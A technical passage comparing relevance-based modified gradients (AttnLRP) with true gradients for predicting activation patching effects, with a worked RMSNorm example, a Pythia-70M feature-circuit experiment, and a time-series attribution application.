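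A modified gradient can predict an intervention better than the true gradient because the true gradient is correct only for tiny changes, and patching makes large ones. Normalisation could explain part of the difference. If a patch changes the vector (1, 7) to (1, −7), the second output of RMSNorm falls from 1.4 to −1.4, a change of −2.8. The gradient predicts −0.056, while treating the denominator as constant gives exactly −2.8. This approximation fails when a patch mainly changes a vector's length. From (1, 7) to (1, 14), the output rises by only 0.01, but the approximation predicts a rise of 1.4. Swapping two names probably changes directions more than lengths, so other tasks could give less favourable results.

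In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for groups of internal features that handle subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Relevance patching found groups about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needs many more gradient computations.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also uses the modified-gradient form of AttnLRP, in this case to estimate how strongly each input series drives a time-series model's forecast. It averages the absolute relevance of each series and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. The two quantities can rank the series differently. Recording a series in metres instead of kilometres multiplies its values by 1,000 and divides its gradient by 1,000. Its relevance stays the same, but its squared gradient falls by a factor of a million, so the substitution makes sense only if all series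 have comparable scales.
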